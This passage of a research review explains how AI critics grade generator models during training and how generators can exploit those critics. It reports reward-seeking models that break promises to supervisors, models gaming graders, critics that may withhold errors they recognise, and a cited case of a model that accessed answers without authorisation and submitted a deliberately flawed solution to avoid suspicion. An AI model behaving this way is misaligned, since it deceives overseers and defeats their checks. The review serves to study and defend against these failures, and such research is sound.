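In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge verified the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarized the critic's arguments. Five pairings are too few to fully separate these two conditions from general ability. A simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points.

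The critic helped mainly by lowering the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the error. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the verdicts and didn't train a generator on them.

### Weak critics that guide stronger models

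A critic may be able to help a more capable generator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revised it. With Microsoft's Phi-4 models as critic (3.8 billion parameters) and generator (14 billion), accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Both gains are measured against the first answer, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

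Bad critiques lowered the share of science questions the strong model solved within four attempts, from 74.8% without any critique to 68.2% when the researchers reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The team then trained strong models to answer as if they had received a critique. The team kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. On the instruction test, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. With a different pair of models, accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

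The filter makes this method safer than rewarding the generator for satisfying the critic, because wrong answers that pass the critic never enter the training data. But the filter requires another way to check answers, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Adversarial critics with an outside check

In *RLAC* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator and a critic against each other. The generator wrote short biographies, and the critic picked one claim that was likely to be wrong. An automatic checker compared the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim was wrong, the critic earned 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the generator earned 1 and the critic 0. The critic therefore gained nothing by inventing errors or overlooking real ones.

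With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

The researchers also tested what happened if the critic stopped learning. In these runs, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies:

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
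|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Retrained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

A higher share of the generator's facts were correct with the frozen critic, but partly because the generator wrote fewer facts. With the retrained critic, the generator made fewer errors and gave more correct information than before.

In a programming task, the critic proposed test cases meant to expose bugs. With a frozen critic, the share of test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With a retrained critic, the share stayed above 39%, even though its generator ended up writing better code, which would tend to lower the share.

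### Models that learn to please their grader

A generator can exploit a critic without representing it, as in the two-error example. It could also learn to predict what the critic rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for the critic's approval behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the critic rewards what the developers want.

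Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that an automatic grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

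The team tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports. In another experiment, the documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training, while the way they handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

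The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one style experiment, beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat. In a similar comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

These results cover only certain coding and honesty tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain in some of them. The documents may also have made one party's wishes more memorable than another's. The researchers examined several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents in later versions, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

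Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets high rewards, so training doesn't push it toward a different aim. Punishing a bad action may only teach the model what the grader rewards in that situation. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because the same strategy works in many environments. A reward-seeking generator could behave well wherever it expected a critic to check its work, and differently elsewhere.

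### When the critic and generator share a model

Developers often build the critic from the same model as the generator, because their best generator is usually also their best checker. This creates three risks.

The critic may make the same mistakes as the generator. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. But the critics in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings were copies of the solver and still exposed many of its errors. The solvers got 60% to 74% of problems right but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, so reviewing an answer brought out knowledge that the model had not used in writing it.

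Another risk is leniency. Elasky and colleagues found that when their critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions rather than objecting to sound ones. The critics may have favored their own model's style, but they may equally have shared its misunderstandings or missed errors too subtle for any critic to catch. A developer could test for favoritism by planting the same errors in work by the critic's own generator and by another model, then comparing the share the critic catches in each. Leniency is most likely if the same model is both generator and critic and is rewarded when its outputs pass. Rewarding the critic for confirmed errors, as Wu and colleagues did, gives it the opposite incentive, and their method worked even though the critic and generator started from the same model.

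The third risk is that the critic recognizes an error but doesn't report it. None of these experiments shows a critic doing this, but in other situations models have hidden what they could do. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. Models may also reason about their graders without putting it into words. Anthropic found internal signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt never mentioned grading.

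Saunders and colleagues found that models could detect some flaws they didn't describe, but this is not good evidence of withholding, because the models may have been unable to explain those flaws. Planted errors and expert reviews can expose a critic that withholds errors people know about, but not one that withholds only errors people would miss. To catch the second kind, a developer needs other evidence, such as formal proofs, failures discovered later, a critic from another developer or signs in the model's internal activity.

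### Fresh reviews and retraining

The most direct remedy is to have experts review a random sample of the generator's current outputs, including ones that pass the critic. In the two-error example, 200 randomly chosen proofs that pass after two rounds of training would include about 17 flawed ones. The experts would expect only 2 based on the old recall figure, so they would soon notice the difference. They would also see that nearly all the errors were misapplied theorems.

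The developer can then retrain the critic on these reviews. If its recall on misapplied theorems rose from 10% to 70%, another round of training would reduce the number of proofs with that error from 92 in 1,000 to about 29. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers alternated between improving the generator and the critic in this way. The new training data should also include errors from earlier rounds, as it did in the prover-verifier games. Otherwise, the critic may stop catching them and the generator may start making them again.

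Retraining makes a critic harder to fool, but it is difficult to say how hard. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new provers to deceive them. After the first round, none of the three types of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's initial training compute. Two types still worked until the fourth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute. A longer or different attack might have succeeded against both verifiers.

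Retraining doesn't help with the errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about, which the experts also miss. These may make up a growing share of the remaining errors after each round.

### Held-out and separate critics

Expert reviews are slow, so a developer can also monitor training with a held-out critic whose scores never affect the reward. If the training critic's scores rise while the held-out critic's scores level off or fall, the generator is probably exploiting the training critic. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three judges this way. With the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising until around the end of the run, but the judges' scores peaked much earlier.

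The held-out critic has to make different mistakes from the training critic, or both scores will rise together. It should come from another model family and, if possible, be trained on other experts' reviews. It also loses its independence if developers use it too often. Choosing the best of 100 versions of a generator by the held-out critic's score favors versions that this critic happens to overrate, and retraining the generator on outputs the held-out critic rejects makes that critic a training critic too.

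Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second critic. They had the generator write answers with the checklist, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the requirements unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the judges' scores peaked. The method needs written requirements for each task, which a critic trained only on expert reviews may not have.

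Besides monitoring training, a separate deployment critic determines which outputs people can rely on. After two rounds in the two-error example, the training critic catches only 10 of the 93 flawed proofs. A deployment critic that still catches half of each type would catch about 46. OpenAI's code reviewer uses different settings from the checks in its training runs, but changing a model's settings doesn't give it different blind spots.

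Separate critics have to be trained on separate reviews. If experts have recorded 1,000 errors, each of two critics can learn from only 500, and both may be weaker than one critic trained on all of them. The developer also has to keep the deployment critic's verdicts out of later training data, because if the next generator is trained on outputs that passed this critic, it will learn to produce the errors the critic misses.
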